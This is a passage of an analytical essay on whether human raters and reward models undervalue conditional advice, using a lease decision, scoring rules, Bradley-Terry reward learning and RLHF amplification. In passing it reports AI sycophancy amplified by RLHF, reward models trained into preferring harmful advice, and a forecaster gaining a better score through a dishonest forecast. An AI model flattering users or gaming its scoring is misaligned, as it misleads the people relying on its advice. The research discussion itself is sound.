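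Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "Who is the highest paid football player?" One simulated user means soccer and another means American football. The answer "Cristiano Ronaldo" satisfies only the first user, and "Joe Burrow" satisfies only the second. If the assistant asks which sport the user means, each simulated user replies and gets the right answer. The method also identifies useless questions. If the assistant asks about the time period, the user says "currently", the assistant still answers "Cristiano Ronaldo", and the user who meant American football gets the wrong answer.

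Training on these outcomes worked better than training on ordinary ratings of the next reply. Zhang and colleagues also found that models could learn from such ratings to ask a question only when it was worth asking.

Later systems judge a reply by more of the conversation that follows it. During training of Microsoft's *CollabLLM*, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation several times from each possible reply. As *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* explains, the system scores each complete conversation and gives the reply the average score. A clarifying question can therefore earn a high reward even though it contains no advice.

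Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement it makes possible:

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

Here, $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the question, $o$ is the user's reply, and $U(y)$ is how good a final result $y$ is for the user. The first term is the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the reply, and the second is the best it can expect without asking. Suppose "Sign the lease" is right for 70% of the owners who send the same message, and every owner knows whether the client has renewed. Asking would raise the chance of correct advice from 70% to 100%, so the question is worth 30 percentage points, before subtracting anything for the owner's time.

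Pranav M R and colleagues applied this idea to image generation. They took detailed descriptions of images, removed some details and rewrote the rest as ordinary requests. The assistant could question a simulated user who knew the full description, and its reward was the share of the missing details it recovered. Some simulated users ran out of patience, so the assistant had to choose its questions carefully. In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped people match a reference image significantly better, with fewer questions and in less time. This is good evidence that training with simulated users can produce questions that help real people.

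These researchers applied the method to clarifying questions, but it should also help conditional answers when the missing fact is about the user's circumstances. A simulated owner who knows about the renewal can follow the matching branch, so the score would include a benefit that an uninformed rater can't see. Whether that benefit outweighs the drawback of a longer answer depends on how likely each case is and how much the right advice differs between them.

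Simulating the user's next message wouldn't be enough when the advice depends on a future event. If the client won't decide until spring, neither a rater nor a simulated owner can know beforehand which part of the advice applies. To measure the value of the conditional answer, the simulation would have to continue through the spring, with the client renewing in some runs and leaving in others, and record what the owner does in each.

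The result also depends on how closely simulated users resemble real ones. A simulated owner who always reads both branches and follows the right one would make conditional answers look better than they are. Scoring conversations by satisfaction could reward the pattern Zheng and colleagues found, in which people were more satisfied with the assistant and accepted more faulty replies. Scoring them by whether the final decision meets the user's requirements would avoid that problem, but only if the simulated user accepts faulty advice as often as a real person would.

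## When does a conditional answer deserve a lower rating?

Raters are biased against conditional answers only if they rate them lower than the answers' usefulness warrants. One way to measure an answer's usefulness is by how well people do, on average, when they follow it.

Suppose the design firm's largest client has a 60% chance of renewing. Signing the lease earns the firm 100 (in thousands of dollars, say) if the client renews and loses it 80 if the client leaves. Waiting, which means renting by the month, earns 20 either way. The expected values of the two single answers are:

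$$\text{Sign: } 0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times (-80) = 28 \qquad \text{Wait: } 20$$

The best single answer is therefore "sign". But an owner who can find out about the renewal before deciding does much better with "Sign if the client renews; otherwise, wait":

$$0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 20 = 68$$

If the time needed to read the longer answer reduces its value to the owner by 2, it is still worth 66, more than twice as much as "sign". A rater who prefers "sign" has therefore chosen the worse answer for this owner.

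The branches don't help an owner who can't find out in time whether the renewal will happen. The owner must still choose between signing and waiting, so the answer is worth at most 26 after the reading cost, and only 18 if the owner can't decide and ends up waiting. This owner needs a probability and a recommendation. With these payoffs, signing beats waiting only if the chance of renewal is above 5/9 (about 56%), so a 60% chance is barely enough. Stating the probability lets an owner who has reason to put it at 50% see that they should wait, and the recommendation helps an owner who has no better estimate.

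### When is a condition worth including?

The value of information is how much better the firm can expect to do if it learns a fact before deciding. Here it is 40, the difference between 68 and 28, which is also the most the firm should pay to learn the fact. But the conditional answer only tells the owner which fact to check, and an owner who already had the client in mind might have checked it anyway. The condition therefore adds at most 40.

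The gain also depends on how likely the client is to renew.

| Chance of renewal | Best single answer | Value of single answer | Value of conditional answer if the owner can find out | Gain after reading cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Wait | 20 | 21.6 | -0.4 |
| 30% | Wait | 20 | 44 | 22 |
| 60% | Sign | 28 | 68 | 38 |
| 90% | Sign | 82 | 92 | 8 |
| 99% | Sign | 98.2 | 99.2 | -1 |

Raters are right to mark down a conditional answer when the outcome is almost certain or when the same choice is better either way. For example, signing the lease might be better either way because the firm could sublet the office at a profit. The condition is most useful when the choice is close.

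Many owners might send the assistant the same message, and only some of them can find out about the renewal. Suppose the others wait when a conditional answer has no bottom line. The conditional answer still does better on average than "sign" if more than about 21% of owners can find out. Adding "if you have to decide today, sign" lowers that threshold to 5%. These figures assume that owners follow the right branch, which the scenario experiments give some reason to doubt.

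Pranav M R and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to value clarifying questions. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) also subtract a penalty for having to read and answer a question. In one set of tests of their system, REVOIR, messages carried no penalty up to a word limit, and the penalty then rose with length.

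The researchers compared REVOIR with two systems that asked questions to reduce uncertainty about the user's meaning, whether or not this would improve the answer. On the ambiguous questions of *CondAmbigQA*, with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, those systems gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. Likewise, a conditional answer should mention an uncertain fact only if that fact would change what the reader should do.

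In some tests, simulated users could correct a wrong answer, and REVOIR often found no advantage in asking first over answering and letting the user object. This is a good argument for giving a single answer about lunch, but a weaker one for the lease, because the simulated users knew what they had meant and could tell when an answer missed it. An owner who reads "Sign the lease" may not realize that the advice assumes a renewal, and so may not correct it.

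### The case against conditional answers

Even when a condition matters, an adviser can state it to avoid the hard part of the question. The owner may want the adviser to judge how likely the client is to renew, and an answer with two branches and no probability leaves the owner to work that out. Anyone could say "sign if business will be good, and otherwise don't" without knowing anything about leases or the firm. A low score for that answer doesn't show a bias against conditional answers.

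Vague conditions can also protect an adviser from blame. An adviser who says "Sign if the client renews and the economy holds up" can excuse almost any failure by saying that the economy didn't hold up. In Davies's economic model, conditions do the opposite, because they let the client test the adviser's competence. But the client can do that only if the condition is clear.

Experts can find excuses for a failed forecast even when the condition is clear. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, Tetlock (1998) found that experts defended conditional forecasts by arguing that they had been "almost right" because the predicted outcome had nearly occurred. Experts with a strong need for closure and simplicity were especially likely to do this. Forecasters could make the same excuse for an unconditional forecast, but with a conditional one they can also dispute whether the condition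 was met.

Finally, each yes-or-no condition can double the number of cases, so an answer that considers the client's renewal, a rent increase and the hiring of a new partner has eight cases to cover. Several probably call for the same action, and a good adviser would combine those. An answer that lists all eight leaves the owner to combine them, and the owner's reading cost may then be much more than 2.

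### Accuracy and informativeness

An answer that covers every possibility can be accurate because it rules out so little. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, studied how people weigh accuracy against informativeness by having them rank estimates by preference. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. The researchers told people that the correct number was 159, but 90% still preferred the estimate "140–150" to "50–300", the only one of the two that contains it (Yaniv and Foster, 1997, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*).

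Yaniv and Foster measure accuracy by dividing the distance between the middle of the range and the true value by the width of the range. The narrow estimate misses by 1.4 times its width and the wide one by only 0.06 times. The wide estimate is far more accurate by this measure, but people evidently cared more that it was uninformative. Their preference is reasonable, since "50–300" barely narrows down the answer.

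Yaniv and Foster's result helps justify a low rating for a conditional answer only when the reader can't tell which branch to follow. To a rater who doesn't know which case applies, the answer may look like "50–300", because it covers both of the firm's options. But a wider range is safer and less informative for every reader, while a condition can make an answer more accurate and still leave it just as informative to someone who knows which case applies.

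Timing also favors informative answers. Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners can reward an informative estimate immediately, but can reward an accurate one only when they learn the truth, which raters seldom do.

The people who give estimates seem to feel this pressure too. In one of the 1997 studies, researchers asked 43 people for ranges they were 95% sure contained the right answer. Only 43% of the ranges did, and the typical participant would have had to make them 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little about a question often gave answers too precise for their own level of confidence, to be informative. When they could say "don't know", some used it to avoid choosing between being informative and being confident. A conditional answer can also avoid that choice, since it can be precise and still be given with confidence.

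How much people value precision also depends on what researchers ask them. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes an experiment by Teigen in which people found a precise estimate more believable than a wider one that contained it. But when other participants were asked which estimate they were more skeptical about, they also picked the precise one. A single rating question might therefore mislead researchers about how people judge conditional answers.

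Formal methods for scoring experts can give accuracy much more weight than Yaniv and Foster's participants did. In an example from TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, two experts gave 90% ranges for five quantities. Only one of the first expert's narrow ranges contained the true value, compared with four of the second expert's wide ranges. The first expert scored 1.18 for information and 0.002 for statistical accuracy, while the second scored 0.18 and 0.61. If we multiply the two scores, the second expert's result is more than 40 times higher. A rater who never saw the true values might easily have preferred the first expert.

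### How to score a conditional forecast

Conditional forecasts can still be proved wrong. The forecasting platform Metaculus accepts pairs of forecasts, one for if an event happens and one for if it doesn't, and scores only the one whose condition is met. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in value if the rival search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if it didn't.

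To reward honesty, the score should follow a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an assistant gives the new office a 90% chance of paying for itself if the client renews and a 20% chance if the client leaves. The client renews, so only the 90% forecast counts:

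$$\text{Office pays for itself: } (0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.01 \qquad \text{It doesn't: } (0.9 - 0)^2 = 0.81$$

If the assistant is 90% confident and says so, its expected score is 0.09, where lower is better. Claiming 100% would worsen the expected score to 0.10, so the assistant has no incentive to exaggerate its certainty.

Conditions can also improve a forecast's score. With a 60% chance of renewal, the office has a 62% chance overall of paying for itself. If these probabilities are right, a single forecast of 62% has an expected score of 0.24, while the conditional forecast has a better expected score, 0.12. But this comparison favors the conditional forecast because the assistant doesn't have to predict whether the client will renew. A fairer test would also score a forecast of the renewal, which would require the assistant to give the probability that evasive answers leave out.

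If the client renews, nobody learns whether 20% was a good estimate for a firm without its main client. Scoring many such forecasts reduces this problem, because some clients will leave. An assistant that doesn't know which clients will leave also has a reason to forecast honestly for both cases, whether the client stays or leaves.

This reason can stop applying when the forecast influences which branch occurs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example that we can adapt to a firm's choice between two offices. The first has a 50% chance of paying for itself, and the second has a 25% chance. The firm will take whichever office gets the better forecast.

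| Adviser's forecast for the first office | Forecast for the second office | Firm's choice | Adviser's expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 25% | First office | 0.25 |
| 20% (dishonest) | 25% | Second office | 0.19 |

The dishonest adviser gets a better score for worse advice, because the outcome at the second office is easier to predict. The firm never rents the first office, so it can't find out that the forecast was wrong.

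Boeken and colleagues show that one remedy is to reward the adviser mainly for how well the firm does, with a small bonus for accuracy, not enough to make bad advice worthwhile. Another remedy is competition: *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that forecasters have no incentive to influence the decision if they compete for accuracy and one forecaster's gain is another's loss. Both remedies require an observed result, which a rater comparing two answers to the lease question doesn't have.

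Some forecasts can be checked without waiting for an outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests whether a model's probabilities, including its conditional ones, are consistent with each other. An assistant that gave the 90%, 20% and 60% figures above but put the office's overall chance at 80% would be wrong, because those figures imply 62%. This kind of check can reveal an error in a branch that never occurs, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

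On some questions, only a conditional forecast can be right, and a rater who insists on a single forecast is asking for one that will prove false because people act on it. In another of Boeken and colleagues' examples, a forecast of many COVID-19 cases leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. A forecast of few cases leads them to do nothing, and cases rise. The conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever they decide.

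### What experts ask for

Expert-written rubrics, which are lists of criteria that each add or subtract points, show what professionals think a good answer should contain. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 law and finance professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria for judging AI answers, with weights from -10 to +10. One category, "Handling Uncertainty", covers answers that state their assumptions, ask clarifying questions or present alternative scenarios. For law, the definition refers to scenarios "that explain how the law applies to different sets of facts", which is very close to a conditional answer.

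A sample finance task is to explain how to keep a liquidity ratio from falling too low in a crisis. The ratio measures whether an institution has enough cash and easily sold assets. Under the rubric, an answer earns 10 points for at least three numerical warning signs and another 10 for stating the steps to take when they appear. It earns 7 points for stating at least five assumptions and 4 for a backup plan in case secured credit lines shrink. Together, these criteria reward a conditional plan with clear triggers, though the question called for warning signs and steps.

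The experts also reward commitment. In a sample law task, New Hampshire prosecutors have charged a man with wiretapping because he recorded a police officer, and his lawyer wants the best defense strategy before trial. The rubric gives 8 points for saying the court will likely dismiss the charge. Mentioning general options, such as the right to a speedy trial, is rated "critically detrimental". An answer can therefore lose points for listing possibilities when the expert thinks the facts favor one strategy.

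These are two examples out of 1,100, but independent experts who reviewed the criteria agreed that 93.9% were justified. They judged the criteria, however, and did not say which answer they would choose.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI answers to health questions, uses similar rubrics. A grader marks whether an answer meets each criterion (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026) draws on HealthBench's theme of responding under uncertainty for a five-point scale. A generic hedge such as "please consult a doctor" scores 2, and an answer that names the source of the uncertainty, such as a missing chest X-ray, scores 3. To score 5, an answer must separate what is established from what is probable, possible or unresolved, explain the important sources of uncertainty, and, where relevant, suggest a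 step that would reduce the uncertainty or explain why nothing can.

By that standard, "I'm not sure, but you should probably sign" would score poorly. "It depends on whether your client renews" would score better, and adding "so call them before you sign" would raise the score further. But this is a proposed scale for medical answers, and it doesn't show how doctors rate conditional answers in practice.

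When physicians apply criteria, they disagree more if information is missing. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether answers met particular criteria (*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, 2026). Other physicians had already labeled some questions by type of uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
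|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only medical uncertainty that more information from the user couldn't resolve | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

The last row resembles the version of the lease question in which the owner knows about the renewal but hasn't mentioned it. Disagreement was also highest for criteria about seeking context (30.0%) and lowest for those about hedging (19.2%). Two doctors could therefore reasonably disagree, despite their expertise, about whether an assistant should ask for missing facts, assume them or cover both cases.

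The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in physicians' disagreement. The figures measure how often physicians disagreed about a criterion, not whether they favored conditional answers.

None of this research had experts and lay raters judge the same conditional and single answers, so it can't show whether experts give credit that lay raters withhold. Rubrics do direct graders to substance they might otherwise overlook. Professionals in consulting, finance, chemistry and physics wrote the criteria for *ProfBench* (2025), and 62.9% of those criteria concern reasoning. But this means that lay raters with a checklist might credit a relevant condition that lawyers might overlook if asked only which answer they preferred.

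## How would a reward model learn to penalize conditional answers?

A reward model could learn to mark conditional answers down even if no rater disliked them. Suppose many raters compare "sign the lease" with "sign if the client renews; otherwise, wait". The question doesn't mention whether the client has renewed, so each rater pictures one case and chooses the answer that works better in it. With the lease payoffs used earlier, including the cost of 2 for reading the longer answer, the vote goes like this:

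| What the rater pictures | Share of raters | Value of "sign" | Value of conditional answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client renews | 60% | 100 | 98 | "Sign" |
| The client leaves | 40% | -80 | 18 | Conditional answer |
| Average over all raters | | 28 | 66 | "Sign" wins 60 to 40 |

Raters who picture a renewal choose "sign" because it saves them a little reading, while those who picture a departure choose the conditional answer because it avoids a disastrous lease. "Sign" wins the vote, although on average it is worth less than half as much as the conditional answer.

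Better-informed raters wouldn't change the result. If the raters were real owners, and 60% of them knew that their client had renewed, each would vote for the answer that was better for their own firm, and "sign" would still win 60 to 40. But raters who considered both cases would compare 28 with 66 and all choose the conditional answer, provided they assumed that the owner could find out about the renewal.

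### From votes to rewards

Most reward models learn from votes through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links the scores of two options to the chance that one beats the other:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here, $A$ and $B$ are two replies to the same question, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, or rewards, that the model gives them. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability, with $e$ about 2.718. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance. If $p$ is the share of votes for $A$, the scores that fit the votes satisfy:

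$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the lease vote, the gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 in favor of "sign". The gap would be the same whether the wrong lease cost the firm 80 or 80,000, because a vote records which answer a rater preferred, not how strongly.

A reward model rarely sees a 60-to-40 split on one question. Most datasets contain only one comparison of any two replies (Whitfill and Slocum 2025, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*), so the model has to infer the split from votes on similar questions. When developers do collect several votes on a pair, they commonly keep only the majority's choice (Zhang, Wang and colleagues 2025, *Diverging Preferences*), which can widen the gap before training begins. If five raters drawn from the same population judged each lease question, the majority would choose "sign" about 68% of the time, and the gap would grow from 0.41 to 0.77.

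### What the votes leave out

The lease vote depends on whether the client renews, but that fact is missing from the reward model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such a fact "hidden context". In its example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns not to mention the grant, which saves most students a little reading but greatly harms the few who need the aid.

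Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks replies by Borda count, which is each reply's average share of the votes against the others. With only two replies, the one that gets the majority of votes ranks higher.

A third reply makes the conditional answer's disadvantage clearer. Suppose some raters also see "wait", which is worth 20 in either case. Raters who picture a renewal rank the replies "sign", conditional, "wait", and the others rank them in reverse. The conditional answer is everyone's second choice, so its average share of the votes is 50%, compared with 60% for "sign" and 40% for "wait". Many conditional answers would have this problem, because a reader who knows which case applies is slightly better off with a shorter answer that covers only that case.

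Hidden context doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that votes rank replies by their average value if the hidden fact changes each reply's value by an independent random amount drawn from the same distribution. Conditional answers are likely to break this assumption because they are meant to make the result depend less on the unknown fact. In the lease example, the value of "sign" differs by 180 between the two cases, while the value of the conditional answer differs by only 80. When the assumption fails, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the right ranking, even with unlimited votes.

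The lease example makes the doubtful assumption that raters always choose the better answer, however small the difference. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) instead assumes that people choose less consistently when they care less. Raters who picture a renewal might then choose almost at random between 100 and 98, while those who picture a departure would nearly always choose the conditional answer, which would win about 70% of the votes. If everyone who pictures a departure votes for the conditional answer, "sign" can win only if more than 83% of those who picture a renewal vote for it.

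So the penalty depends on whether a small preference is consistent. It could be, since anyone can see which of two answers is shorter, but the payoffs alone don't imply that it is.

Gölz and colleagues also prove that inconsistent votes don't fully solve the problem. If each person casts one vote, every training method falls short of the best average result in some situations, and RLHF has much weaker guarantees than the best method they studied, Nash learning from human feedback. That method looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in a vote. But with only two replies, it also favors the majority's choice, so it wouldn't help a conditional answer that loses the vote 60 to 40.

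A more direct remedy is to ask raters how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay to replace one reply with a better one. In the lease example, 60% of raters would offer 2 for "sign" and 40% would offer 98 for the conditional answer. The average is 38 in favor of the conditional answer, which equals the difference between 66 and 28.

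The labelers reported that naming an amount took only 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary vote. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on votes, but it had the advantage of being tested on the same kind of judgment it was trained on. The raters also didn't actually pay, and someone with no lease to sign may not feel a loss of 80 the way an owner would.

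### How training can enlarge a small gap

How much training enlarges the gap depends on the weight, $\beta$, that developers give to RLHF's penalty for departing from the original model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what happens if training fully succeeds. For two replies, the result is:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{original odds} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

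The odds are the chance of "sign" divided by the chance of the conditional answer, and $p$ is again the share of votes for "sign". With a 60-to-40 vote and a weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that gave the two answers equally often before training would then give the conditional answer about 2% of the time.

The table shows how this share changes with the penalty weight and the vote, starting from 50%.

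| Penalty weight | Conditional answers after a 60–40 vote | Conditional answers after a 52–48 vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 31% |
| 0.05 | 0.03% | 17% |
| 0.01 | Almost none | 0.03% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically use weights between 0.01 and 0.1, so the example takes the mildest setting in that range.

A reward model that fits the votes less strongly has the same effect as a larger penalty weight. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant is equivalent to dividing the penalty weight by that constant. If the reward model learned only half of the 0.41 gap, the conditional answer would be left with 12% at a weight of 0.1, the same as with the full gap at 0.2.

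The result also depends on how often the original model gave conditional answers. If it gave them 95% of the time, they would still make up 25% of replies after training with the full gap and a weight of 0.1. If it gave them 5% of the time, they would fall to about 0.1%. If it never gave them, this kind of training couldn't introduce them even if raters preferred them, because the formula only reweights replies the model already produces. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this dependence "preference collapse" and reports it in experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

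Slocum and colleagues attribute the amplification to the penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts. The second account fits the lease example better, because conditional answers become rarer as the penalty gets smaller. But Slocum and colleagues point out that the usual penalty uses one setting both to keep the model close to the original and to keep its replies varied. They separate the two so that developers can increase variety on its own. At one setting of their method, a 60-to-40 vote produces a 60-to-40 mix of replies.

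For the lease, that would raise the share of conditional answers from 2% to 40%. This helps, but the owner would get the better answer only by luck. Varied replies are useful when people want different jokes or stories, but the problem here is that the reward gap favors the wrong answer. If it favored the conditional answer, amplification would be desirable.

Amplification also requires an existing preference. In Community Alignment, answers that depended on the person won about 50.5% of comparisons. If that were the true win rate of conditional answers, training with a weight of 0.1 would raise their share from 50% to about 55%.

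All of these figures assume that the reward model fits the votes exactly, that training reaches its theoretical optimum, and that nothing else about the two replies affects their scores. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and some models don't narrow their replies at all. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some are more varied than the text they should match, and that models lose variety at different stages of training. More thorough optimization wouldn't necessarily keep replies varied. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that when the penalty weight is low, the training objective itself often specifies a narrow range of replies.

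Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several replies and keeping the one with the highest score. The size of the gap between scores then hardly matters. Suppose half of the replies are conditional and "sign" always scores even slightly higher. With six replies, a conditional answer is kept only when all six are conditional, which happens one time in 64. In practice, a well-written conditional answer might outscore a poor unconditional one, so conditional answers would be kept more often.

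*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tested this kind of selection on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several new replies, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. This supports the general prediction that selection moves a model toward the kind of reply with the higher average reward, though the experiment didn't involve hedges or conditional answers.

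### Divided raters and decisive reward models

A reward model that reproduced the lease vote would at least show that raters were divided, because a gap of 0.41 is small. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models reflect such divisions, using two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of replies. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters disagreed about which reply was better and at least one had a strong preference.

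The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why. Missing details in the question contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements, as when the two replies addressed different but reasonable readings. Length contributed to about 40%. One question was whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply discussed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. Raters can disagree about how much detail a conditional answer needs even when neither reply picks an option.

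Reward models left similarly large gaps between the scores of two answers whether raters were divided or agreed on which was better. This was true even when the researchers trained a model on every individual vote instead of the majority's choice. They also tested whether a small gap could identify the pairs that divided raters. The results for ordinary reward models were between 0.40 and 0.49, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

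The lease example's assumed gap of 0.41 may therefore be too small. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, a model trained on majority choices gave the reply it favored an average 79% chance of winning, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.3. If a reward model learned that gap from the lease vote, then with the formula's penalty weight at 0.1, fewer than one answer in 100,000 would be conditional. This is an extrapolation, because the study didn't compare single answers with conditional ones.

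Zhang, Wang and colleagues got better results by training reward models to predict a range of scores for each reply. On MultiPref, such a model scored 0.62 at identifying divisive pairs and predicted which reply people preferred as well as ordinary models did. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed a similar method and suggested using it cautiously, by judging each reply by the low end of its range. In the lease example with three replies, "sign" is either the best or the worst and the conditional answer is always in the middle, so this rule could favor the conditional answer. But it also favors safe, middling replies to questions where nothing important is missing.

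*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models can exaggerate or even reverse raters' preferences. The study examined replies that differed in length, use of lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two replies used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. In controlled tests, where the researchers rewrote a reply to add a list, preference models favored the list version 89.5% of the time.

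Some of this increase is expected. A reward model always gives the same reply the same score, so if it has learned even a small bonus for lists, the list version will score higher whenever nothing else differs. People also preferred lists in the controlled tests, and the models agreed with them fairly closely there.

The results for vagueness are harder to explain in this way. Reward models favored vague replies much more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority in over half of the comparisons. Like a poor conditional answer, a vague reply covers many points without being specific. A reward model could therefore overrate "it depends on several factors" while underrating a conditional answer that names the deciding fact. The vague replies were about language-technology research, though, so it's uncertain whether the result applies to advice.

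### Learning from hedges and weak examples

A reward model could also learn to penalize conditional answers even if its training pairs contain none. Raters often reject refusals and deflections, which tend to use the same words as conditional answers, such as "if", "depends" and "may". If qualified wording and avoiding the question nearly always occur together, a penalty on qualified wording fits the raters' votes about as well as a penalty on avoiding the question. The two penalties give different results for a good conditional answer, which uses qualified wording but still answers the question.

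Puri and Prakash (2026) show in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* that a reward model can generalize far beyond a narrow set of examples. They further trained two strong reward models on 1,000 pairs in which the preferred reply gave harmful medical or financial advice. Before this training, one of the models never scored the harmful reply higher in tests on eight kinds of advice. Afterward, it preferred the harmful reply about 86 to 97% of the time in the seven areas it hadn't trained on, including law, careers and home repairs.

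The new preference carried over less well to open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On these, the reward model favored the harmful reply 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training. Generalization depended on how closely the new questions resembled the training examples. It isn't known whether conditional answers resemble hedges or refusals closely enough for a learned penalty on those to carry over. Puri and Prakash also trained on pairs that all favored the same kind of reply, while ordinary preference data contains many hedged replies that raters chose.

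Familiar wording could add to the problem. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters favor text that seems typical. Across 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct, they considered the more typical reply more helpful. According to the paper, when replies are equally good, training on such ratings raises the original model's probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for typical text. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 0.1, a 60-to-40 lean toward single answers would become about 69 to 31. The researchers didn't check whether single answers are more typical than conditional ones, but this seems likely if most written advice omits its conditions.

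Finally, a reward model can't learn the value of good conditional answers from data that contains hardly any. Shapira and colleagues explain that only pairs with one reply of each type can directly teach a reward model how the types compare.

A reward model can learn to penalize good conditional answers if most of the conditional answers in its training data are poor. Suppose that 90% of them are vague and win 40% of their comparisons, while the other 10% give a clear action for each case and win 70%. Together they win 43%. A reward model that can't distinguish the two kinds will score both lower than single answers, even though raters liked the clear ones. A larger dataset with the same mix could help the model learn the difference, but only if it contained enough of the clear answers.

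Training can make this shortage worse. Developers often collect new comparisons of replies from the latest version of their model. When half of its replies are conditional, about half of randomly drawn pairs contain one conditional and one unconditional reply. Once conditional replies fall to 2%, only about 4% of pairs do, so even raters who value good conditional answers would have few chances to correct the reward model.

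## Do current reward models and AI judges mark conditional answers down?

The best evidence about current reward models concerns hedges, not conditional answers. The 2023 reward model that Zhou and colleagues examined scored hedged openings far below plain ones, and newer models have much the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the one that led a public ranking at the time; one from the research institute AllenAI; and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa.

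The researchers used four sets of questions with known answers, covering math, reasoning and general knowledge. They stated each answer plainly ("The answer is...") and with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). An unbiased reward model that can handle the questions should rank the versions like this:

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

Here $r$ is the score, $C$ a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $U$ the hedge. This ranking allows some penalty for hedging, since a correct answer is better without needless doubt. But a hedged correct answer should still score higher than any wrong answer, and a wrong answer should score higher with a hedge than without one, because the hedge warns the reader.

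The reward models broke both of these rules. When only the correct answer was hedged, its win rate fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On math problems, the top-ranked model, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored the hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. All five models also generally scored wrong answers higher without the hedge.

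The models also penalized doubt when it was warranted. On math problems where Skywork-Llama-8B had ranked a wrong answer first, it always scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version.

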